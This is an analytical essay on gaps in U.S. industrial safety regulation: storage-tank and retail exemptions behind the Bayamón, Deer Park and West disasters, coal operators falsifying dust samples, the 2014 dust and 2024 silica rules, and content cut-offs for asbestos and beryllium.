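Caribbean Petroleum's terminal at Bayamón, near San Juan, stored gasoline and other fuels in 48 tanks. On 23 October 2009 a five-million-gallon tank overflowed while workers were unloading gasoline into it from a ship. The tank had no high-level alarm and no automatic shutoff. The site's gauges often malfunctioned because the company had not maintained them properly, according to Safety+Health's *CSB issues final report on Caribbean Petroleum explosion, makes recommendations*.

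Gasoline spraying from the top of a tank breaks into droplets, which evaporate quickly. At Bayamón the vapour cloud spread over 107 acres before it ignited. The explosion and fires damaged 17 tanks and about 300 homes, injured three people and lasted almost 60 hours.

A very similar accident had happened four years earlier at Buncefield in England, where a gasoline tank overflowed and the resulting explosion injured 43 people and did $1.5 billion of damage to nearby property. OSHA's original judgement that these liquids had less potential for catastrophe therefore looks wrong for at least one ordinary failure, overfilling a large tank.

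The Meer decision made no difference to Caribbean Petroleum. Its tank was part of a storage terminal, so it would have been exempt even if OSHA had won that case. This is a clear coverage gap, because the drafters had chosen to exempt what the company was doing, and it didn't have to change its operations to qualify.

CSB's *Caribbean Petroleum Tank Terminal Explosion and Multiple Tank Fires* (2015) found that no rule required the terminal to assess its risk to the surrounding community or to have an independent safeguard against overfilling. CSB asked OSHA to require such safeguards in its older flammable liquids standard, along with hazard analysis, reviews of changes and equipment maintenance.

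### Butane in a naphtha tank at Deer Park

Intercontinental Terminals Company (ITC) stored chemicals and fuels for customers in 242 tanks at Deer Park, near Houston. It applied the process safety standard to a few products, including butadiene and liquefied petroleum gas, and treated the rest as exempt. Tank 80-8, an 80,000-barrel atmospheric tank, held naphtha.

In 2014 a customer asked ITC to inject butane into the tank. Butane, which on its own is a gas at room temperature, raises the octane level of naphtha. Managers considered whether the change would bring the tank under OSHA's standard and decided it would not. A vice president told investigators that the product was still naphtha, according to CSB's *Storage Tank Fire at Intercontinental Terminals Company, LLC (ITC) Terminal* (2023).

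On 17 March 2019 the seal on the tank's circulation pump failed. The blend leaked for about half an hour and then caught fire. No alarm sounded during the leak because the tank had no gas detectors, and nobody could close the valves from a safe distance. The fire burned for three days and destroyed 15 tanks. A containment wall later gave way and released roughly 500,000 barrels of fuel, chemicals, firefighting foam and water, closing seven miles of the Houston Ship Channel. The accident injured no one, but ITC put its property damage at more than $150 million.

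EPA's Risk Management Program has no exemption for atmospheric tanks, and this one held about 1.4 million pounds of butane, 140 times the programme's threshold. The programme still did not cover it, because of a provision on mixtures that EPA had added in 1998. When a listed flammable substance makes up at least one per cent of a mixture, the owner must count the weight of the whole mixture, unless the owner can show that the mixture's flammability rating is below 4, the highest on a scale used by fire officials. A liquid with a flashpoint below 73 °F is rated 4 if its boiling point is below 100 °F, and 3 if its boiling point is higher.

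ITC produced documents that rated its blend, which was a little over 8 per cent butane, at 3. The sign on the tank showed a 4, and CSB declined to endorse ITC's figure. If ITC was correct, EPA's rule did not count the butane because it was dissolved in enough naphtha, although the same butane stored alone would have triggered the rule. Gasoline also usually rates 3, so the same provision excludes the fuel that exploded at Bayamón and Buncefield.

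The evidence suggests that ITC did not shape the change to fit the exemptions, since the customer wanted a higher octane level and the tank was already atmospheric. But the exemptions probably made the request easier to accept. If OSHA's standard had applied, ITC would have needed a full hazard analysis and a maintenance programme for the pump, and would have had to weigh their cost against the value of the customer's business.

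CSB concluded that both exemptions contributed to the accident, and that the accident probably would not have happened if EPA's rule had applied. Its best evidence is a 2014 hazard review in which ITC's team recommended gas detectors near the tank. ITC never installed them and kept no record of why. Either agency's rules would have required ITC to follow up on the recommendation and document the outcome.

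Even if the standard had covered ITC's tanks, they might not have had detectors in 2019. An employer can settle a recommendation by giving written reasons for rejecting it, and CSB (2022) asked OSHA to tighten that part of the standard. Coverage would still have given ITC several more chances to find the problem, which is a strong argument for it.

OSHA cited ITC under the process safety standard for four serious violations and proposed a penalty of $53,040. One citation described ITC's pipes as equipment used to inject and mix butane. That wording suggests OSHA saw the tank as more than storage, which would have fit the exception Miles kept open in 1997. No judge ruled on the point. ITC contested the citations, and the two sides settled in September 2020. OSHA removed the references to the process safety standard, and ITC admitted no violation.

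In return, ITC agreed to do much of what the standard would have required for 180 of its remaining tanks. It had to compile safety information, review hazards, update procedures, verify training and set up inspections, with deadlines of up to 30 months. According to CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary*, ITC later adopted a process safety programme for all its atmospheric tanks in hazardous service, and CSB closed its recommendation on the matter in July 2025. The settlement probably improved safety at Deer Park more than the proposed fine would have, but it applied only to ITC and did not resolve the legal question for other terminals.

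Texas also responded by proposing a state rule for large storage tanks. The draft used EPA's provision on mixtures, so it would not have covered Tank 80-8 either, as CSB pointed out.

### Fertiliser dealers as retailers

OSHA exempted retailers on the reasonable assumption that they sell hazardous materials to the public in small containers, packages or allotments, and so do not present the hazards of a site that handles them in bulk. A shop that sells small propane cylinders is one example.

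OSHA's guidance then counted a business as a retail facility if it made more than half its income from direct sales to end users. A farmer who buys ammonia to fertilise his own fields is an end user, even if he buys it by the ton. A dealer with large ammonia tanks could therefore qualify, even though OSHA had assumed that retailers did not have chemicals in bulk quantities.

The income test is a poor proxy for the risk. A dealer that sells only ammonia is exempt if 60 per cent of it goes to farmers and the rest to other dealers, but not if only 40 per cent goes to farmers, though its tanks may be the same in both cases.

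Under OSHA's interpretation, this test exempted West Fertilizer Company in West, Texas. CSB found that the company was storing 34,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia in 2013, more than three times the threshold, and had held 54,000 pounds in 2006 and 2011. There is no sign that it arranged its sales to qualify, and a business that supplies local farmers would normally pass the test anyway. A dealer with a large wholesale trade could in principle avoid the standard by moving that trade into a separate company.

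On 17 April 2013 a fire at the West site set off an explosion of fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate that killed 15 people and injured more than 260. OSHA's standard does not list that substance, so abolishing the retail exemption before 2013 would have brought West's ammonia under the standard but not its ammonium nitrate.

Ammonium nitrate's omission from the list is hard to explain by OSHA's own criteria. OSHA chose reactive chemicals with the two highest danger ratings, 3 and 4, and ammonium nitrate had a rating of 3. OSHA considered adding it in the late 1990s but gave up, citing limited resources and other priorities. Other reactive chemicals were also left out. CSB counted 167 serious accidents involving uncontrolled chemical reactions between 1980 and mid-2001, and more than half involved chemicals that neither OSHA's standard nor EPA's rule covered.

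After the explosion, OSHA tried to narrow the retail exemption with a July 2015 memo that dropped the income test and limited the exemption to businesses classed as retail trade in the federal industry codes. Those codes put farm supply dealers under wholesale trade, so dealers with at least 10,000 pounds of ammonia would have had to comply with the full standard. That would also have moved many of them into the strictest tier of EPA's programme.

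The Agricultural Retailers Association and the Fertilizer Institute, two trade groups, sued OSHA over the memo. OSHA argued that the memo only interpreted the existing text, which an agency may do without consulting the public. In September 2016 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the memo was a new safety standard because it was meant to correct a particular hazard, and that OSHA had to give public notice and take comments before issuing one. The court set the memo aside without deciding whether ammonia dealers should be exempt.

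The ruling left the broad income test in place. OSHA had also introduced that test through guidance, without a public rulemaking, but the trade groups had no reason to challenge it. OSHA found it much easier to widen the exemption informally than to narrow it again.

### Reasons for keeping the exemptions

OSHA's two original reasons are still the main arguments for the tank exemption. EPA gave similar reasons for its provision on mixtures, saying it wanted to concentrate on the most hazardous operations and avoid duplicating other requirements.

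The argument about duplication is weaker than it sounds. OSHA's flammable liquids standard dates from 1974 and draws on the 1969 edition of a fire code. By 2012 the code's publisher had issued 14 newer editions, while OSHA's standard had hardly changed. CSB also objects that the standard covers tank design but not maintenance or the management of changes, where the failures at Motiva and Deer Park occurred.

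Fertiliser dealers have a better case for exemption. Ammonia did not cause the explosion at West, and a separate OSHA standard already governs how dealers store and handle it. Many dealers are small, and the process safety standard imposes the same paperwork on them as on a chemical manufacturer. If some stopped selling ammonia because of the cost, farmers would have to haul it further, which is also risky. These points suggest that lighter duties might suit a dealer better than either the full standard or a full exemption, though they don't show that 54,000 pounds of ammonia in a small town is safe.

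The evidence against the exemptions is also limited, because CSB investigates accidents. Its cases show that exempt tanks can fail catastrophically, but not how often. Four or five disasters cannot establish whether exempt tanks fail more often than covered ones. Given the size of the hazard, though, they are enough to refute the assumption that a catastrophe was unlikely to start in an exempt tank.

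### CSB's recommendations and OSHA's revision

CSB broadened its recommendations as accidents accumulated. Its 2002 recommendation concerned only tanks connected to a covered process. It would have reversed the effect of the Meer decision but would not have covered terminals such as Caribbean Petroleum's. In 2014 CSB urged OSHA to abolish the exemption, tighten the flammable liquids standard, or both. It also advised against distinguishing storage tanks from process tanks, since both had failed catastrophically. In July 2023, after Deer Park, it replaced its earlier recommendations with a request to eliminate the tank exemption, and asked EPA to cover flammable liquids with a rating of 3.

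CSB asked OSHA to set conditions on the retail exemption, such as a maximum quantity and container size. These would bring the exemption back to its original reason, that retailers sell chemicals in small packages, which a dealer with a 50,000-pound ammonia tank could not claim to do. CSB also asked OSHA to add ammonium nitrate to the list of covered chemicals.

OSHA has long agreed with part of this. According to the 1997 memo, the agency had asked its rule-writers to consider covering connected tanks. After West, President Obama ordered a review of chemical safety rules, and in December 2013 OSHA asked for public comment on covering connected tanks, which it said would make workers safer. A panel of small businesses gave its views in 2016, and the project then moved to a list of long-term actions. OSHA invited comments again in September 2022. Its spring 2023 agenda listed the revision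 at the pre-rule stage, before a proposal is published, and both exemptions remain in the standard.

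## Dust limits in coal mines, where operators took the samples

Congress set the first comprehensive dust limit for American underground coal mines in 1969. Miners who breathe coal dust for years can develop black lung, an incurable and often fatal scarring of the lungs. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the counterpart to OSHA for mines, enforces the limit. MSHA relied heavily on samples that mine operators collected themselves to judge whether their mines complied.

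An operator could get a low result by improving ventilation or spraying more water on the coal. It could also get one by sampling on a slow day, which was lawful up to a point, or by illegally moving the sampler into clean air.

### How operators took the samples

The 1969 act limited respirable dust, which is fine enough to reach deep into the lungs, to 2.0 milligrams per cubic metre of air. Kelly (1991), in *MINES TO GET TAMPER-RESISTANT TESTING EQUIPMENT*, reported that operators had to take samples six times a year in each area where they mined coal, over five production shifts each time. A crew that worked 250 shifts a year would be sampled on 30 of them, or 12 per cent.

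A miner in a dusty job wore a small pump, or the operator attached one to the mining equipment. The pump drew air through a device that removed the larger particles, and the fine dust collected on a filter inside a sealed plastic cassette. The operator mailed the cassette to an MSHA laboratory, where technicians weighed the dust. The operator controlled every step before the weighing, much as an AI developer controls the process when it tests its own model for dangerous abilities.

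The samples had to come from shifts with a minimum level of production, because cutting more coal usually makes more dust. Before 2014 that minimum was half the average production during the previous set of samples. If a crew's air contained 3.0 milligrams of dust per cubic metre at normal production, and dust rose in proportion to output, a shift with half that output would give a reading of 1.5. The mine would pass even though its miners normally breathed one and a half times the limit of 2.0. A set of samples from slow shifts would also lower the minimum for the next set.

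### Averaging five shifts

MSHA compared the limit with the average of the operator's five samples, so one very dusty shift could disappear into four cleaner ones. Suppose the five readings were 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 and 4.0 milligrams:

average = (1.2 + 1.4 + 1.5 + 1.6 + 4.0) ÷ 5 = 1.94

The mine passed, although the dust was at twice the limit on one shift. Five readings could average up to 2.0 milligrams, for a total of 10.0, so if four were 1.0, the fifth could be as high as 6.0.

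Congress meant averaging over several shifts to be temporary, and the 1969 act allowed it for only 18 months. After that, regulators had to measure dust over a single shift, unless two cabinet secretaries found that such a measurement would not accurately represent that shift's conditions. In 1972 the secretaries issued such a finding, which kept averaging in place.

MSHA's *Determination of Concentration of Respirable Coal Mine Dust* (2000) explains the secretaries' mistake. They had compared the average of ten samples from each working section with the average of the two latest ones, and the two averages were statistically equivalent in only 9.6 per cent of comparisons. This showed that dust levels varied a lot from shift to shift, so a sample or two could not represent the air a miner breathed over the long run. But under the act, the question was whether a sample could represent the shift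 on which it was taken, and a sample can do that even if the shift was unusually dusty.

The secretaries may also have had practical reasons. According to MSHA, government and industry officials feared at the time that judging mines on single shifts would lead to more findings of violation and disruptive orders to close mines.

The medical argument for averaging is that black lung depends on how much dust a miner inhales over a career, and five typical shifts give a better estimate of that than one. But the operator had some freedom to choose which shifts to sample, and the argument fails if those shifts were not typical. Congress had also written the limit to protect miners on every shift.

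In 1997 the government reversed the 1972 finding so that MSHA could cite a mine based on one full-shift sample. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the new finding in September 1998. MSHA proposed the finding again in 2000, along with a plan for its own inspectors to take over compliance sampling from operators in underground mines.

### The 1991 tampering citations

By then MSHA had good reason to distrust some of the samples. *MINE SAFETY TAMPERING CHARGED* (Edwards, 1991) reports that Peabody Coal, the country's largest coal producer, pleaded guilty on 17 January 1991 to falsifying dust samples and agreed to pay a record fine of $500,000. A much larger set of accusations followed, with a different outcome.

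Those accusations rested on pale circles in the middle of dust filters. In Ezel's *Keystone Coal Mining Corporation (FMSHRC Master Docket 91-1)*, a legal site's copy of a 1995 ruling, the commissioners trace the suspicion to Robert Thaxton, an MSHA industrial hygienist. In 1983 he blew air backwards through 25 to 50 cassettes to see whether an operator could remove dust that way, and the air left white circles on the filters. In February 1989 a technician noticed a similar circle on a filter from a Peabody mine, and by August MSHA was checking filters from coal mines across the country for what it called "abnormal white centers".

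On 4 April 1991 Labor Secretary Lynn Martin announced 4,710 citations to the operators of 847 mines for allegedly tampering with dust samples. MSHA had checked roughly 120,000 samples from 2,000 mines, so the citations covered about 4 per cent of the samples but more than 40 per cent of the mines. It proposed penalties of about $6.5 million. The department also ordered operators to use tamper-resistant cassettes and, as Kelly reported, barred 60 company employees from taking samples. Industry officials replied that there was no evidence of tampering, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Charges Fraud in Coal Dust Samples*.

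Many operators contested the citations before the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission. Judge James Broderick combined the cases to decide whether a white center on a filter proved that the operator had deliberately altered the filter's weight. He read the rule against altering a filter's weight as covering only intentional acts, so the government had to prove intent as well as a loss of dust.

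The government's scientists found that blowing air backwards through the cassette was the most probable cause of the marks. The operators' scientists produced similar marks by dropping the equipment or striking its hose. One of these scientists twice dropped a 31-pound toolbox on a hose in the courtroom, and a white center appeared on the filter each time.

Statisticians for the two sides also disagreed about when white centers became less common. On 19 March 1990, MSHA began rejecting any sample with a white center. If operators were blowing dust out of filters, they would then have had a reason to stop, whereas accidents should have continued to produce white centers at about the same rate. The government's statistician found a marked decline in white centers after that date. The operators' statistician found that the decline had begun in September 1989 and that there was no statistically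 significant change in March.

Judge Broderick found that the cited cassettes had less space between the filter and the foil in front of it than later cassettes did, and that filters with less space were more likely to develop white centers. Accidental white centers could therefore have become rarer even if operators had not changed their behaviour.

In July 1993 he ruled that the government had not shown that deliberate tampering was the only reasonable explanation for a white center. After a second trial, which covered only Keystone Coal Mining's Urling No. 1 mine, he again found that the government had not proved its case. In November 1995 the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission affirmed both decisions and vacated all 75 citations against Keystone. The government appealed on both the general question and the Keystone evidence, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the commission in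 *Secretary of Labor v. Keystone Coal Mining Corporation* (1998).

These rulings do not show that the other operators were honest. Judge Broderick had kept evidence about practices at particular mines out of the first trial, and he accepted that someone blowing into a cassette could have made the marks. MSHA had tried to prove thousands of individual frauds with a physical sign that accidents could also produce. A witness who had seen the tampering would have given it a stronger case at any given mine.

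### Comparing operators' samples with inspectors' samples

MSHA's inspectors take their own dust samples, so distortion in operators' samples can be detected without interpreting marks on filters. Researchers can compare an operator's results with an inspector's for the same job, in the same mine and in the same months. If the operator's results are consistently lower, something about how it samples is lowering them.

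Operators' samples could show less dust than inspectors' without any tampering, because operators could lawfully sample on slow shifts. Similar results would not prove that operators sampled honestly, since both sets could be too low. Inspectors have to travel to the mine and go underground, and an operator that sees them coming can slow production or turn up the ventilation before they take samples.

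Readings close to zero are more suspicious than readings just under the limit, because cutting coal almost always makes dust. In April 1991 the head of MSHA, Bill Tattersall, said the agency was examining operator samples with zero or trace dust to see whether operators had taken them in the proper places. An operator that leaves its sampler in clean air gets a reading far below the limit, so an analyst who looked only for clusters of readings just under 2.0 milligrams would miss this kind of fraud.

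### The Armstrong Coal prosecutions

Miners provided the evidence that led to a criminal case in western Kentucky. A group of them complained about dusty conditions at two Armstrong Coal mines, Parkway and Kronos, and met with a lawyer. In July 2018 federal prosecutors charged eight former supervisors and safety officials with conspiring to defraud MSHA between 2013 and 2015. In 2019 they added a ninth defendant, Glendal Hardison, who had managed all of Armstrong's mines in the area.

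ISHN's *Coal company officials charged with lying about Black Lung risks* (2019) reports that a grand jury alleged that officials took samplers off miners early in their shifts and moved the samplers to cleaner air, replaced the miners who ran the dustiest machines with others who were not wearing samplers, and submitted results for days when the mine was closed. Prosecutors alleged that this let the company avoid the cost of improving ventilation and limiting production.

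On 17 November 2021 a jury in Louisville acquitted four of the defendants: Hardison, former Parkway superintendent Charley Barber, former Parkway safety director Brian Keith Casebier and former section foreman Dwight Fulkerson. The jury deliberated for about two hours, according to Click2Houston's *4 ex-coal mine officials cleared in Kentucky fraud trial* (2021). The defence had argued that the four men took no part in rigging the pumps and never explicitly ordered anyone to break the rules.

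The other five defendants reached plea agreements that spared them felony charges. Two of them, Steven DeMoss and Ron Ivy, had worked as safety officials. According to the Justice Department, they repeatedly took samplers off miners before the sampling period ended and put the samplers in clean air. Each received six months of probation. Prosecutors never charged Armstrong, which had gone bankrupt in 2017.

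The convictions of DeMoss and Ivy establish that officials at Armstrong moved samplers to get lower readings, but prosecutors did not persuade the jury that the four men on trial had conspired with them. The practice may have been much more widespread. WOUB's *Federal Prosecutor Charges Coal Company With Faking Dust Samples* reports that Mike Wilson, a former Armstrong miner who helped alert inspectors, said he had tampered with dust pumps at every mine where he worked because he would otherwise have lost his job. This is one man's account and no court has tested it, but it shows why miners might be slow to report cheating.

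### The 2014 coal dust rule

MSHA's 2014 rule left operators to do most of the sampling in underground mines but removed several lawful ways to get a low result. The mining industry challenged the rule, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld it in *National Mining Association v. Secretary, U.S. Department of Labor* (2016).

Operators must now sample the whole shift. Previously they could stop after eight hours, even though many miners work longer. If a miner breathes air with 1.8 milligrams of dust per cubic meter for eight hours and 4.0 for another two, a sample of the first eight hours would have met the old limit of 2.0, but the average for the whole shift is 2.24. The rule also lowered the limit to 1.5, starting in August 2016.

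Production during sampling must be at least 80 per cent of the average over the last 30 production shifts. In the earlier example, a crew that normally works in 3.0 milligrams of dust could get a reading of 1.5 by cutting half as much coal. At 80 per cent of normal production, the reading would be 2.4, well over either limit. The 30-shift average also makes the benchmark much harder to lower, because the operator would have to produce less coal for weeks, not just on sampling days.

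For the dustiest jobs, operators sample 15 consecutive shifts every quarter. This doubles the sampled shifts per year from 30 to 60, and requiring consecutive shifts makes it harder for operators to leave out a bad one. An inspector can also cite a mine based on a single full-shift sample, so four clean shifts no longer offset a dusty one.

Since February 2016 operators have had to use continuous personal dust monitors for this sampling. A miner wears the monitor, which measures dust during the shift and displays the result, so the operator can fix a ventilation problem the same day instead of waiting for a laboratory to weigh a filter. It also means no one can tamper with a sample by blowing into the cassette before mailing it. But a safety official could still take the monitor off a miner and leave it in clean air, and catching this would depend on the miner noticing and being willing to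 report it.

The rule's effect on disease is hard to judge because black lung usually takes many years to develop. In August 2026 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency, reported on lung X-rays from the previous five years. It found that 32.5 per cent of central Appalachian miners with at least 25 years underground had black lung, according to WKMS's *High rates of black lung disease have coal miner advocates demanding action* (2026). The rate was one in five in 2018 and less than one in ten in 1999, according to KFF Health News' *Black Lung Disease Remains a Threat, but Federal Officials Delay Effort*.

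These figures are alarming, but they are weak evidence about the effect of the 2014 rule, because a miner with 25 years underground in 2026 started by 2001 and worked at least 13 years under the older rules. Disease in younger miners is better evidence, since a miner who was 28 in 2025 turned 18 in 2015, after the first parts of the rule took effect. NIOSH found increases across all age groups, including miners in their twenties and thirties, according to Grist's *As black lung disease surges, the Trump administration proposes ‘deregulatory’ protections*. That counts against any claim that the rule solved the problem, though disease might have risen even faster without it.

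Cheating on samples cannot easily explain the whole increase in black lung. In federal inspectors' samples, average dust exposure for the operators of continuous mining machines fell by 86 per cent between 1968–69 and 1998, from 7.7 milligrams to 1.1. The rate of black lung began to rise soon afterwards. Even if inspectors saw mines on less dusty days than usual, a fall of that size was probably mostly real.

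A better explanation is that the dust changed. Mines have used up many of the thicker coal seams, so miners cut through more of the surrounding rock. Cutting the rock releases silica, which NIOSH research has found to be about 20 times more toxic than coal dust. Dust that meets a limit on total weight can therefore become more dangerous if a growing share of it is silica.

### The 2024 silica rule

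The older rules for coal mines do take account of silica, mainly by tightening the limit on total dust. When quartz, the main form of silica in rock dust, makes up too much of the dust, the permitted amount of dust is

dust limit in milligrams = 10 ÷ percentage of quartz

If the dust is 10 per cent quartz, the limit is 1.0 milligram of dust, which contains 100 micrograms of quartz. At 20 per cent quartz, the limit falls to 0.5 milligrams, which also contains 100 micrograms of quartz.

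In April 2024 MSHA halved the permitted amount of silica to 50 micrograms, the limit OSHA already applied in other industries, and set an action level of 25. The new limit would apply to silica directly, in all mines. Industry groups sued, and on 11 April 2025 the Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court, put the compliance deadlines on hold, three days before coal operators would have had to comply. MSHA confirmed in *Silica Enforcement for Metal and Nonmetal and Coal Mines* (2026) that it was still enforcing the older standards.

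On 10 November 2026 MSHA proposed a revision that would keep both numbers but change how the agency uses them. The 2024 rule let MSHA cite an operator whose own samples exceeded the limit. Under the proposal, it could cite an operator only if an inspector's sample was at least 21 per cent over the limit, according to WKYU's *Federal mine regulators move to loosen a major black lung safety rule* (2026). That is a reading of about 60 micrograms.

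The margin is meant to allow for measurement error, and MSHA already uses one for coal dust. With the older type of pump, an inspector's single sample must reach 1.79 milligrams, 19 per cent over the limit of 1.5, to support a citation. Such a margin protects operators from penalties caused by inaccurate readings, but it also means a mine whose air always contained 55 micrograms of silica would seldom be penalized.

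Relying on inspectors alone is a more serious change. Barab (2026), in *MSHA Silica Proposal*, a critical newsletter article, notes that MSHA generally visits coal mines only four times a year, and other mines twice. Suppose a mine exceeds the limit on one shift in ten, and an inspector takes one sample at each of four visits. The chance that at least one of the samples comes from a shift above the limit is

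1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34 per cent

With 30 honest samples from the operator, the chance of detection would be about 96 per cent. Inspectors' actual chance of detection may be lower still. Sisk's *Black Lung Activists Hope That ‘Reforms Are Imminent’* reports an analysis by the Appalachian Citizens' Law Center, according to which MSHA samples only half of active coal mines for silica, and 17 per cent of those it samples exceed the 2024 limit.

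The miners' union did not trust the operators, so in 1991 it wanted MSHA to take over dust sampling. Advocates for miners now object to a proposal that would base citations on MSHA's samples alone. Inspectors' samples are more trustworthy, but there are far fewer of them, which partly reconciles the two positions. Radmacher (2026), in *Trump-Vance admin's proposed silica dust rule decimates black lung protections*, accepts that relying on MSHA's samples could work if the agency had enough money and staff, but argues that the administration has cut both.

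The proposal would remove one motive for operators to falsify silica samples, since a high reading could no longer lead directly to a fine. But it would also let them take fewer samples, because they would test "as frequently as necessary" instead of on a fixed schedule and could skip miners they judged unlikely to be exposed at or above the action level. An operator that underestimated the dust would then have no measurement from which to discover the mistake. The proposal would also exempt mines that produce absorbent minerals for products such as kitty litter from all the silica requirements.

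MSHA estimates the changes would save mine operators $28.7 million a year, of which only $2.43 million would go to coal companies. Emily Sarver, a mining expert at Virginia Tech, told Grist she would rather see the proposal move forward than wait years for a tighter limit. Her argument has some weight, since even a limit enforced at 60 micrograms would be stricter than the roughly 100 that miners may breathe today. She also considers the 2024 rule's sampling scheme chaotic because it relies on many laboratories instead of MSHA's own. The public can comment until 11 January 2027.

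## Content and exposure cut-offs for asbestos, beryllium and silica

Coal mine operators could falsify dust samples because they controlled the equipment, and even an honest sample describes the air on only one shift. A regulator can avoid air sampling by testing the material instead and exempting anything that contains very little of the dangerous substance. A laboratory can test a batch of insulation before it leaves the factory, and the result holds wherever builders use it. But the test doesn't show how much dust they will make. Roughly,

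airborne substance = dust in the air × share of the substance in the dust

A content limit restricts a substance's share of a material, but not the amount of dust. If the air is dusty enough, a worker can inhale a dangerous amount of a substance that makes up only a tiny fraction of the material.

### The 1 per cent limit for asbestos

Asbestos is a group of fibrous minerals that resist heat. Inhaled fibres can scar the lungs and cause cancer, often decades later. Builders used to spray asbestos mixtures onto steel beams as fireproofing, and in December 1971 EPA proposed to ban spraying buildings with any material that contained asbestos.

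Commenters objected that the proposed ban would cover materials with the traces of asbestos found in many natural substances, and products whose makers added a very small amount to improve them. EPA's final rule, *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1973), instead limited sprayed insulation and fireproofing to 1 per cent asbestos.

EPA chose the 1 per cent limit to ban materials with significant quantities of asbestos while allowing traces and very small additions. It did not derive the limit from an estimate of the risk at that level. Products then in use contained 10 to 80 per cent asbestos, so the limit easily separated the two groups. EPA also allowed for the poor accuracy of the available tests, which cost about $300. Their results could be wrong by half in either direction, so a material with 1 per cent asbestos might test at 0.5 or 1.5 per cent.

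The agency would have had trouble regulating the dust itself because nobody had a satisfactory way to measure asbestos emissions. It thought some level of exposure carried no detectable risk, but it did not know what that level was.

OSHA then adopted the figure, defining asbestos-containing material as anything with more than 1 per cent asbestos, and Congress used the same cut-off in a 1986 law on asbestos in schools. EPA kept the limit in 1990, citing what microscopes could detect. In a 2004 memo, reprinted in EPA's *Framework for Investigating Asbestos-Contaminated Superfund Sites* (2008), the agency told staff who clean up polluted land that the threshold "is not risk-based". It added that the figure's wide use might have led site managers to assume anything lower was safe. The limit in EPA's *Standard for spraying* is still 1 per cent.

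### Dust from Libby vermiculite

Vermiculite is a mineral that expands when heated, which makes it useful in attic insulation, fireproofing and potting soil. A mine near Libby, Montana, owned by W. R. Grace from 1963, produced about 80 per cent of the world's supply until it closed in the early 1990s. The ore was naturally contaminated with tremolite, a toxic form of asbestos. In an internal Grace memo, *Insert for the Libby Section*, Wolter (1990) estimated the ore's tremolite content at 5 to 7 per cent. Grace said in sworn answers in a lawsuit that purification left at most traces of tremolite in its finished products.

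Even traces of asbestos in a material could put dangerous amounts into the air. Grace surveyed its customers' factories in 1978 and 1979, and the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Indictment* (2005) of the company and seven of its managers describes the results. At one fertiliser factory, the vermiculite contained 0.039 per cent tremolite, about a twenty-fifth of the 1 per cent cut-off. Two workers who emptied bags of it had average exposures of 6.83 and 7.8 fibres per cubic centimetre of air, when OSHA's limit was 2. These figures come from an accusation, and a jury acquitted Grace in 2009. But they fit EPA's 2004 memo, which reported that soil with much less than 1 per cent asbestos, at Libby and elsewhere, could release unacceptable amounts into the air.

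The result is less surprising given how little a fibre weighs. If all the tremolite in one gram of that vermiculite consisted of fibres 5 micrometres long and half a micrometre thick, the gram would contain more than 100 million of them. The old limit of two fibres per cubic centimetre equals 2 million per cubic metre, so a single gram could in principle bring more than 50 cubic metres of air up to that limit. Most of the fibres would stay in the material, but a worker emptying sacks all day handles far more than one gram.

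The number of fibres released depends mainly on what people do with the material. Ploughing contaminated soil releases far more than leaving it alone. EPA's 2008 framework notes that no one has found a reliable way to predict the concentration in air from the concentration in soil, and it recommends that investigators disturb the soil while wearing air monitors. NIOSH similarly warns workers that a vermiculite test result below 1 per cent asbestos can be falsely reassuring, according to FMLink's *NIOSH recommends precautions for workers exposed to vermiculite contaminated with asbestos*.

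Deaths from asbestosis, the scarring disease, were 40 to 80 times higher than expected at Libby between 1979 and 1998, according to GAO (2003), the auditing arm of Congress. The 1 per cent cut-off does not explain all of these deaths, because miners and mill workers breathed dust from ore with far more than 1 per cent tremolite.

EPA's rule missed the mine for a different reason. It covered mills and factories that handled commercial asbestos, not ore in which asbestos was a contaminant, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA's Actions Concerning Asbestos-Contaminated Vermiculite in Libby, Montana* (2001). EPA had meant to return to contaminated minerals later. In 1987 it reviewed 88 earth materials and identified vermiculite as one of four, besides asbestos itself, that were highly likely to contain asbestos. It then dropped the work because it needed the staff and money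 to carry out the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act. The gap in coverage at Libby therefore existed without any action by Grace, and lowering the cut-off to 0.1 per cent would not have closed it.

### Whether manufacturers reformulated

The maker of a fireproofing spray with 10 per cent asbestos could avoid the 1973 rule by reducing the asbestos to 0.9 per cent. There is little evidence that any manufacturer did this.

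In an August 1972 letter, the manager of W. R. Grace's fire protection products told a business contact in Houston that the company was preparing to replace MK-3, a sprayed fireproofing that contained asbestos, with "non-asbestos Mono-Kote" (W. R. Grace, 1972). Grace planned to keep selling MK-3 until it no longer could. The new product cost more, and the manager worried about customers whose contracts specified the old one.

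This is good evidence that a company changed a product because of a rule. But eight months before EPA adopted the 1 per cent limit, Grace was preparing for the complete ban that EPA had proposed. The letter therefore cannot show that Grace designed the replacement to fall just below that limit.

The cut-off may still have helped Grace. *Beltsville, MD*, a report on a plant that processed Libby vermiculite, notes that Monokote contained Libby asbestos as well as chrysotile, a commercial asbestos that Grace added. If Grace had removed the chrysotile but kept any Libby vermiculite in the recipe, the product would still have contained tremolite. The proposed ban would have stopped builders from spraying such a product, but the final rule allowed it as long as the total asbestos content was no more than 1 per cent.

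To show that manufacturers aimed for the cut-off, a researcher would need their recipes or test results from before and after 1973. A group of products that went from 10 per cent asbestos to 0.8 per cent would be persuasive, while a drop to none would suggest that the rule had worked as EPA intended.

### The two-part exemption for beryllium

Beryllium is a light metal used in aerospace alloys and electronics. Its dust can cause lung cancer and an incurable lung disease. OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to Beryllium* (2017) cut the eight-hour limit from 2 micrograms per cubic metre of air to 0.2. It also set an action level of 0.1 and a limit of 2.0 over any 15 minutes.

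A material is exempt only if it contains less than 0.1 per cent beryllium by weight and the employer has objective data showing that exposure will stay below the action level under any foreseeable conditions.

Objective data means information about the exposure that a particular material or task produces, such as an industry-wide survey of air measurements or a calculation from the material's composition. It must come from conditions that closely resemble the employer's own or are likely to cause more exposure. A small workshop can therefore use a trade association's measurements instead of hiring someone to sample its air. The weakness is that the employer decides whether the workshops the association measured were similar enough.

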